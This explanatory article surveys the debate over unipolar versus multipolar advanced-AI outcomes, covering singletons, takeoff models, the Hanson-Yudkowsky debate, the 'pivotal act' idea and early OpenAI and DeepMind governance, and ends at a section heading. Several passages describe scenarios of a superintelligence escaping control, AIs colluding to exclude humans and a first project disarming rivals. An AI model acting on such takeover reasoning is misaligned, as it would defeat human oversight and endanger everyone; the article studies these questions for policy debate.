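# One dominant AI power or many: where the main camps stand and why

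## What AI polarity means and how a position on it is built

AI polarity is the number of independent actors that hold decisive power over advanced AI and, through it, over the world. An outcome is unipolar if there is one such actor and multipolar if there are several or many. Both terms come from the study of international relations, where scholars classify periods of history by the number of great powers.

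The debate concerns AI systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. A country, company or machine that reached that level well before anyone else might be able to impose its will on the rest. Some people see this as the technology's chief danger, while others see it as the only safe way to end an AI race. Many doubt that anyone could get so far ahead.

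### One situation, three counts

Writers on AI polarity use "unipolar" and "multipolar" to describe different things. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligent AI systems. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts nations. The London policy institute Chatham House applies "multipolar" to the AI industry and its market. The situation in late 2026 looks different under each of these uses.

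One way to count AI powers is by company. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul finds dozens of companies with competitive models in China, including the food-delivery firm Meituan. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and change the model. These models trail the American leaders by some months. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December 2026, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and the labs may have stronger models they have not released. The company count is therefore three if a lag of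 a few months is enough to deprive a developer of decisive power, and much higher if it is not.

If only states are counted, there are two AI powers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "currently bipolar". In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in the chip clusters that train and run AI, and China had 15%. All three leading labs are subject to one of those two governments, which raises the question of whether they are independent actors. Segal treats the labs as geopolitical powers in their own right and regards the contest between firms and the state as unsettled. His example is the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even while Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran.

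*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects a government to win a contest with an AI company. The government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it once it becomes alarmingly strong. If that is right, the US government could make the three labs a single pole whenever it chose.

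If the powers being counted are AI systems, there are none today, because no system holds decisive power of its own. There are many candidates, since each lab runs several models and many copies of each. Whether the copies of one model would count as one actor or thousands depends on whether they would pursue the same goals.

The three counts can also change independently. Merging the American labs into a national project would cut the number of leading American developers from three to one but leave two rival states. A victorious state might run dozens of AI systems from competing suppliers, which would be unipolar in states but multipolar in systems and companies. Rendall and colleagues describe a worse combination, in which two states race each other and end up under a single AI. A state with a decisive lead could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but if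 its superintelligence escaped control, the AI would be at the top.

There are also many intermediate positions. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum that runs from one global authority with one superintelligent system to a loose network of people and AI agents under shared rules, with a handful of nationalised projects somewhere in the middle.

### The shared vocabulary

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents have adopted it. A singleton therefore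 need not be a tyranny or be ruled by AI, and it could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. For Bostrom, its main attraction was that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The holder may choose not to, so the advantage can exist without a singleton. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the size of the lead needed changes over time, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

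Whether this term applies also depends on whether one is counting countries or groups within them. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed that the United States had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world, but thought that any small group inside it would have struggled to do so.

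Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable, with less and less human work.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The definition doesn't specify who those people are, so an AI that obeys a dictator would count as aligned. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud argues that even AI aligned to particular people or groups could lead civilisation towards outcomes that no one wants.

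Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes practically impossible to reverse. *What is Lock-In?* collects definitions of the term, including Jess Riedel's, which starts from an AI singleton whose values never change, and Lukas Finnveden's, which requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Under Finnveden's definition, a multipolar world could also be locked in, for instance into a permanent arms race.

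### Likely, desirable, or still open to influence

People arguing about polarity often merge three separate questions: which outcome is likely, which is desirable, and which anyone can still influence. An answer to one does not answer the others. In his note, Bostrom discusses the first two under separate headings. He lists a singleton's possible benefits and risks, chiefly that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. He also judges that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, a forecast that a reader could share even while dreading the outcome.

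Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take up all three. On desirability, they imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain their way into a coalition. They tentatively prefer the second outcome, but concede that long wars between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, and that a single superintelligence might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

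For likelihood they build a small model. The first powerful AGI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the second sets up a defence as soon as it can. Call the time that takeoff lasts T, the second AGI's lag L, the time needed to prepare an attack A and the time needed to prepare a defence D. The attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D. T appears on both sides and cancels, so the first AGI ends up alone whenever

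A < L + D.

The defender must be able to defend faster than its rival can attack, because it also has to make up its lag. If the lag is months while attack and defence take days, the two authors' illustrative probabilities imply a 92% or higher chance of a unipolar outcome. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that takeoff lasts equally long for both AGIs, that they cannot strike a bargain, and that there is only one round.

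The same inequality implies that anything that shortens the lag or speeds up defence makes a multipolar outcome more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such measures, but they tell readers who think a single AI is safer to reverse every recommendation, since the forecasting model is equally useful to both sides.

Some people hold that Western AGI development will end up in one project whatever anyone does, so it is best to start shaping that project early. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that this would follow if a single project were inevitable, but disputes that it is. It argues that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but a second one can still cover its costs if revenues are more than double the cost of training. Governments can get involved through contracts without merging projects. Requiring the leading project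 to sell cheap access to its nearly best models would help prevent it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. These arguments concern what policy could do, and they do not show that any government will do it.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the American government assumes there is a race and acts on the slogan, it could provoke one.

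### How forecasts and values combine

A position on polarity needs both forecasts and a view of how bad the various failures would be. In an example with invented numbers, a government can have one AI project or several. With one project, there is a 10% risk that people lose control of AI and a 20% risk that a few people use it to entrench their own rule. With several projects, competition leads developers to cut corners, and the risk of lost control rises to 20%. But the rivals check one another, and the risk of entrenched rule falls to 5%. If the two risks are simply added together, the total is 30% with one project and 25% with several.

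| | Risk of lost control | Risk of entrenched rule | Sum if both are equally bad | Sum if entrenched rule is half as bad | Sum if entrenched rule is one and a half times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Several projects | 20 | 5 | 25 | 22.5 | 27.5 |

If both outcomes are equally bad, several projects look better, with a risk score of 25 against 30 for one project. If entrenched rule is w times as bad as lost control, one project scores 10 + 20w and several score 20 + 5w. The scores are equal when w is two thirds, so anyone who puts w below that should prefer one project. Two people who agree on all four probabilities can therefore still want opposite policies because they weigh the outcomes differently.

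Someone who weighs the two disasters equally would switch in the other direction, to one project, if good design could bring its risk of entrenched rule below 15%. For that person the quality of the design is a crux, a question whose answer would change their position. Forethought doubts that design can lower the risk that much, because checks and balances inside a single project would be a matter of policy, and so easier to remove than pressure from real competitors.

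People disagree about the weight, and both sides are guessing at the character of an AI that nobody has built yet. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards a w above one. He argues that today's AI systems behave better than most people, and that a person willing to seize the world is likely to be self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic. He grants that an AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone badly wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a commenter recalled that various people there had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover.

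Forethought's stance on a single Western project has the same structure. It tentatively opposes centralisation because of the risk of concentrated power. It puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and says that a high enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh its case against centralisation.

### The camps

Eight groups have shaped the argument.

- Many early safety thinkers, writing from the 2000s on, saw a single well-designed authority as the way out of dangerous competition.
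- The frontier labs set out to build AGI for the benefit of everyone and became one another's rivals.
- Advocates of distributed AI services want many specialised systems, each doing a bounded task, in place of one superintelligent agent.
- Open-weight advocates want capable models published so that no company or government can monopolise them.
- Accelerationists want AI to advance faster and with fewer restraints, and are divided over whether national dominance should be the aim.
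- Multilateralists want governments to control or build advanced AI together, and one of their plans, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), urges countries outside the two leaders to act before "the bipolar structure consolidates".
- Supporters of a democratic lead want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.
- Opponents of concentrated power fear above all that AI will let a very small group take control of government, the economy or armed force.

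Many people belong to more than one of these camps. Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta published the weights of its Llama models, yet in August 2026 Zuckerberg stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Forethought argued in 2024 against merging the Western projects, then published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), about the idea that governments should develop AGI together. Fear of concentrated power is a reason both to oppose a merger of companies and to support a partnership of states. Forethought reasons that if the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government, it is safer for several governments to control it, because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

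## Early safety thinkers and the case for a single authority, from the 2000s

This camp formed in the early 2000s, when few AI researchers thought much about AGI. Its best-known members are Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both thought that a world of many competing powers would handle superintelligence badly, so people often call them "pro-singleton", although their positions have changed a lot since.

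### Bostrom's argument for a singleton, and against one

Bostrom wrote his note on the singleton in 2005 and published it in 2006. His argument starts from coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all sides held back but no side can safely hold back alone. Bostrom lists four that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level:

- Arms races, including races for weapons that nobody has invented yet. These are costly even if no war follows.
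- A race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources that belong to no one. Bostrom takes this prediction from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who went on to argue against Yudkowsky.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or elite gains a decisive technology and uses it against everyone else. That winner might form a singleton too, but one that the world had set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.
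- Evolution towards a future nobody would want. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, and there is no firm reason to think that happiness will be part of it. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

This argument supports only a good singleton. Bostrom warns that a bad one would have no neighbours to help correct it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and foreign inventions eventually filter in. Reformers can also point to better-run neighbours. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might keep a bad singleton in place for ever.

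An agency with the power to overrule everyone can end an arms race, but that same power prevents anyone from correcting it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might choose to preserve a variety of societies inside itself, but this helps only if the singleton is good to begin with.

His forecast that a singleton will probably form rests partly on history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international organisations, and he expects this trend to continue one step further, to a singleton. The trend is fairly weak evidence for that last step, since the members of today's international bodies keep their own armies. He also points to better surveillance, a possible breakthrough in AI, and the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations, each after a world war. He concedes that widespread cryptography could make a centralised singleton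 harder to form.

### An AI that acts on humanity's wishes

Bostrom did not say who should decide a singleton's goals. Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that an AI singleton should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better people together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his wish. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to make this kind of correction for everyone, including corrections to their moral views. It would act where these corrected wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent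 something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, it should shut down safely.

Yudkowsky meant the single AI as a starting point. Its first task would be to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. He chose this design to keep the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", from imposing their own morality. He thought they deserved no larger vote than anyone else, but admitted that they would still choose the definition from which everything else followed.

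Hanson pressed this point four years later, arguing that Yudkowsky would still be the one choosing the procedure, however impartial it was, and that many people would regard an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that seizing a whole pie is morally different from dividing it into equal shares, even though the person with the knife decides in both cases. His reply answers the charge of selfishness, but other people would still have no say in whether anyone should impose such a procedure.

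The 2004 proposal also depended on winning a race. Yudkowsky thought that growing computing power made it steadily easier for careless people to build a dangerous AI but no easier to build a safe one. A careful team would have to raise the money, solve the technical problems and launch its system before anyone else succeeded. The plan made sense only if one project could get far enough ahead for its choices to determine the outcome.

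### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

A long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 was mainly about whether one project could do that. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, local explosion of intelligence.

Hanson began with an imaginary company that uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out such a plan for computers in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and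 users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had depended on outsiders for its chips and electricity, so its gains could not compound. A project whose AI did the research, and later the manufacturing, would keep its gains to itself. To show that even a small lead might then matter, he imagined rival teams running uploads (human minds copied onto computers) at 10,000 times human speed. If one team found a way to make its uploads think 50% faster and the others took 50 minutes to catch up, its researchers would have almost a year of working time in between, which they could use to find the next improvement.

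Hanson's crucial question was what makes an AI better. He argued that if most improvement comes from accumulated content, such as knowledge, data and many small modules, developers will trade it and adopt common standards, and the whole sector will advance together. One project can pull far ahead only if improvement comes mainly from deep insights into architecture, the basic design of the system, and there are a great many to find. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it would be very hard for AIs with different designs to trade what they had learned.

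They also disagreed about the evidence. Hanson noted that most AI researchers and growth economists expected nothing like a foom. Yudkowsky cited the origin of life and the appearance of human minds as precedents. Hanson saw no reason to prefer those to farming and industry, whose inventors had not taken over the world. Both were reasoning from very few cases. They were also sometimes arguing about different speeds. Hanson took the claim to be that an AI would go from insignificance to world dominance in about a week. Yudkowsky expected some years of growth before the critical point, and said that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well.

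Hanson feared that talk of a decisive race could start one, because sides that believe the winner will take everything will stop sharing and prepare to fight. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen where hoarding discoveries lets a leader dominate and sharing them prevents it. But he thought AI was different because a single discovery could give one participant the option of taking over, no matter how much everyone had shared before.

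Yudkowsky and Hanson also considered what would happen to people if many AIs advanced together. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would gain by agreeing to cut humans out, since humans would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them. Hanson replied that the AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace with one another, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. On Hanson's view, humans are safe in a multipolar outcome only if AIs cannot easily write rules that protect one another and leave people out, and neither man showed whether they could.

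Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about values than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because rivals would waste resources on defence and nobody could stop the owner of a distant star system from torturing captive minds. But if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would fall back on a constitutional order under majority control. At minimum, he wanted "certain stable global properties" that would rule out the worst abuses. Hanson approved of someone planning for a sudden takeover, though he thought the scenario was getting too much attention. When asked about unlimited power, he said he would take it if someone he trusted less was about to do so.

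### From a lead to dominance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the case for a decisive lead into a more orderly argument. He expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

An AI system's rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, each gain in intelligence increases optimisation power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly.

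The next step is to compare the length of takeoff with the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival. In past technology races, the lag has often been between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and there will be time for imitation, theft and government intervention. Takeoffs lasting months or years could produce either outcome. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's later model, by contrast, the length of takeoff does not affect the result.

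Bostrom thought that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage might have fewer reasons to hold back than the United States had when it alone possessed the atomic bomb, because an AI need not share people's aversion to risk or face opposition within its own organisation. Forethought suggests, in what it labels speculation, that the first project to reach superintelligence might use such an advantage to quickly raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and block all rival projects.

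*Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts the competing takeoff arguments by their assumptions, distinguishes AI progress that projects sell from progress that they keep for themselves. If selling or renting out the best AI is the most profitable course, rivals with money can buy what the leader has. If a project earns more by using its AI to improve itself, and the returns keep rising, its lead can grow until nobody can close it. Leaks work against the leader, and so would a coalition that punished any AI for seizing resources. A project that expects a takeover to be possible may also give up profits to attempt one, or spend heavily to stop someone else. Forecasts based on ordinary business incentives could therefore miss a takeover attempt.

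*Superintelligence* also gave Bostrom's fullest account of what would happen if no one pulled ahead. He compared human workers with horses, whose numbers collapsed once engines could do their work more cheaply. When people can copy digital workers at will, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which could be far below what a human needs to live. People who own capital might become very rich, while everyone else would depend on charity or the state. The number of digital minds would grow until each earned only enough to keep running. Competition might eventually select for minds that work efficiently and enjoy nothing. Bostrom called the possible result "a Disneyland without children", meaning a society of great technological achievement with nobody in it to benefit.

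He thought such a world might not stay multipolar, since one party might pull ahead in a later transition or all of them might unite by treaty. Hanson accepts much of the economics but is far less troubled by it. In 2008 he had already described copied minds who were only mildly upset at dying, because recent copies of them lived on, and said this did not seem terrible to him.

### Bostrom's later proposals

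The clearest later endorsement of concentrated power as a safety measure is in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018). They considered what to do if superintelligence made it easy to invent a cheap doomsday device, or if competition led developers to neglect safety. One response was to improve existing global governance gradually. Another was to prefer paths that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", so that the actor could stabilise the world if disaster threatened. They said only that policy "could" involve this, and did not say which actor they would trust.

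A year later Bostrom extended the argument to technology in general. His vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials, he argues, enough people would have wanted to cause mass destruction that deterrence and ordinary policing would have failed. Two remedies would work against many such inventions: very effective surveillance and policing inside every country, and global governance strong enough to solve coordination problems between countries. He had said in 2005 that every singleton could provide the second. He was describing what safety would require if the hypothesis were true, and he acknowledged that both remedies could serve a tyrant.

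Bostrom (2025) takes a different direction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. His proposal starts from roughly the present arrangement, in which companies develop AGI under government regulation. He would open those companies to shareholders worldwide, including rival governments, and make it as hard as possible for the host state to seize them. If powerful people everywhere owned part of the leading companies, they would have a reason to defend property rights and less reason to join a reckless race. Hanson had similarly proposed in 2008 that competing AI projects buy shares in one another so that losing would matter less.

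Bostrom argues mainly against nationalisation, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the inequality of each arrangement using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same share and 1 if one person holds everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if every American had an equal stake in it.

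Those figures are a poor guide to control, however. Bostrom's sample company has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. A handful of people could therefore make the decisions even if ownership were wide. The host government would also keep the power to block products or stop development altogether. Bostrom accepts that rival states would probably continue their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency.

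He takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. A single company could more freely turn down a harmful but profitable product, because no competitor could step in to sell it. Competition among several companies would reduce their profits and spread the benefits more widely. He proposes the model without great conviction and intends it for the period before full superintelligence, leaving later arrangements to people who will know more.

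### From a pivotal act to a halt

Yudkowsky kept to the idea of a decisive first system for longer. In 2022, in a list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote about a "pivotal act", in which the first group to build an AI it could trust with even one large task would use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He reasoned that a safe AI that did nothing about the others would only delay catastrophe until a less careful developer caught up. This idea is narrower than a singleton, because the system would have to act only once and would not have to govern, but it would still need a decisive advantage for a short time. Hanson's 2008 objection applies too, since other powers that learned of the plan would have reason to attack first.

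By then Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to have such a system in time. He had never claimed to know how to build one, and in 2008 he described it as an unsolved mathematical problem that gifted researchers might yet solve. He also dismissed attempts to build AI without understanding how it worked, because nobody could predict a good outcome from them. He named neural networks in particular, which developers later used to build the most capable AI, still without understanding how it worked.

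This loss of confidence reverses the case for building powerful AI first, because a decisive lead is valuable to a careful team only if the team can control what it builds. If nobody can, the AI gains the advantage, whoever launched it. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it was founded to do.

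Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Under the draft treaty that MIRI published the same year, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, moves large stocks of AI chips to monitored sites and restricts dangerous research. Unlike a short pause, the treaty has no fixed end. Other advocates of international control have designed quite different treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want to rule out superintelligence forever, though. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to eventually help the world through the transition.

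Bostrom's own paper shows how far he and Yudkowsky have separated. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching whenever

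(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting can be better still if safety research is making progress, and for many of his assumptions the best course is to advance quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

*Full speed ahead*, an essay on the mathematician Olle Häggström's Substack, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent. The paper's argument is narrower. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse its evaluative stance all things considered. Counting the interests of future generations would make extinction much worse and so favour more caution.

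Even under Bostrom's model, MIRI's estimate of the danger would justify refusing to launch now. At a 99% risk of extinction, life expectancy is 14 years with a launch and 40 without one. The model also recommends never launching if the risk is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it. For people who accept his framework, one key question is whether researchers can make progress on alignment at a useful pace. Bostrom treats that as an open question, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

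### Whether "pro-singleton" still fits

The label fits Yudkowsky's views in 2004 and 2008 reasonably well, although he would have accepted a constitutional order instead of a ruling AI. It fits Bostrom less well, even then. He thought a singleton was likely and saw large benefits in a good one, but he gave almost as much space to the harm a bad one could do.

Calling either man an advocate of a single authority misdescribes what he now proposes. Bostrom would spread ownership of AGI across the world and is neutral between one company and several. He has not withdrawn his forecast that a singleton will eventually form, but that forecast is not a recommendation. His investment model is compatible with the forecast because the model covers only the transition.

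Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule for the whole world, which is closer to the old position. They still think that developers cannot safely stop one at a time and that someone must bind them all. But an AI treaty would not by itself create a singleton as Bostrom defines it, because its members would keep control of their own territory, taxes and armies. MIRI is asking for a world with many states and no superintelligent AI. People who fear concentrated power can still object that policing the world's chips would take a strong and lasting authority.

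## How the frontier labs first defined who AGI was for, 2010 to 2022

The founders of the first AGI companies knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had read *Superintelligence* before they started OpenAI. The founders of each lab came to believe that they were the careful team Yudkowsky had wanted to build AGI first, and that someone else was the danger.

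### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to press reports at the time, they insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's membership.

DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win back some independence. They had sold the company before settling who would oversee it, so every later safeguard needed Google's consent. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

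### OpenAI as a counterweight

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which contains emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and through two of the company's blog posts. Both sides had reasons to release whatever helped their case, so the record is incomplete.

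A month later Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

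This plan spread the use of AI widely but left control to the one organisation that would build AGI first, with five wealthy men deciding the hard cases. Hanson had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's plan in 2008.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its early filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, included the aim of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In March 2016 co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* about how wide distribution would make the world safer. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he did not claim to have all the answers. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's later model, a small lag can upset that balance.

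Musk mainly feared DeepMind. In February 2016 he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" but cited no evidence that Hassabis wanted this. DeepMind's founders also came to worry about control by a single company, in their case Google.

### What "open" meant

In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered for the founders, and Musk replied "Yup" to his answer. Sutskever accepted that if takeoff was fast, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, "but it's totally OK to not share the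 science". He added that sharing was still right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI's later secrecy was therefore consistent with what its founders had privately agreed. The public had less reason to expect it, since the early filings also referred to openly sharing plans and capabilities. In his draft for *Wired*, Brockman wrote that giving away research might not always be best, but he didn't mention recruitment.

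Bostrom worked through the same problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and judged that more openness would mostly do good in the short term. But publishing code and science near the arrival of advanced AI could bring competitors closer together. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that year to work on safety. If publication cuts the lead to a month, the developer may lose the race if it takes longer than that on a safety measure. Publication also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, because it lets outsiders help with safety and judge what a project intends without giving them the means to overtake it.

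OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019. GPT-2 generated fluent text, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version at once, two larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, two graduate students had released their own replica. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

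Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credits that worry with leading to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. The staged release left OpenAI with little control over GPT-2, since everyone had the weights in the end. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model instead. Many people could then use it, but on terms that OpenAI alone set.

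### The 2017 dispute over an "AGI dictatorship"

By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In July, Sutskever thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion in total, still far more than they expected to raise from donors. They began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Brockman also sketched a later stage, a "government project", and wrote two question marks in place of a date.

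Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to Brockman, to hold between 50% and 60% of the shares. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members and his influence fell to about 25%.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake in going along with this. They argued that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, so it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Nothing in the structure would stop Musk if he changed his mind as AGI came closer, though they did not accuse him of planning to become a dictator. They also disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than any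 individual in it.

They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted the chief executive title and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk broke off the talks within minutes. Early in 2018 he argued that only Tesla, his car company, could fund even a weak counterweight to Google, and in February he left OpenAI's board.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 with Altman as chief executive. The non-profit's board controlled it, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This arrangement avoided a controlling shareholder but made OpenAI dependent on investors, who would expect it to keep competing.

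### The Charter, clause by clause

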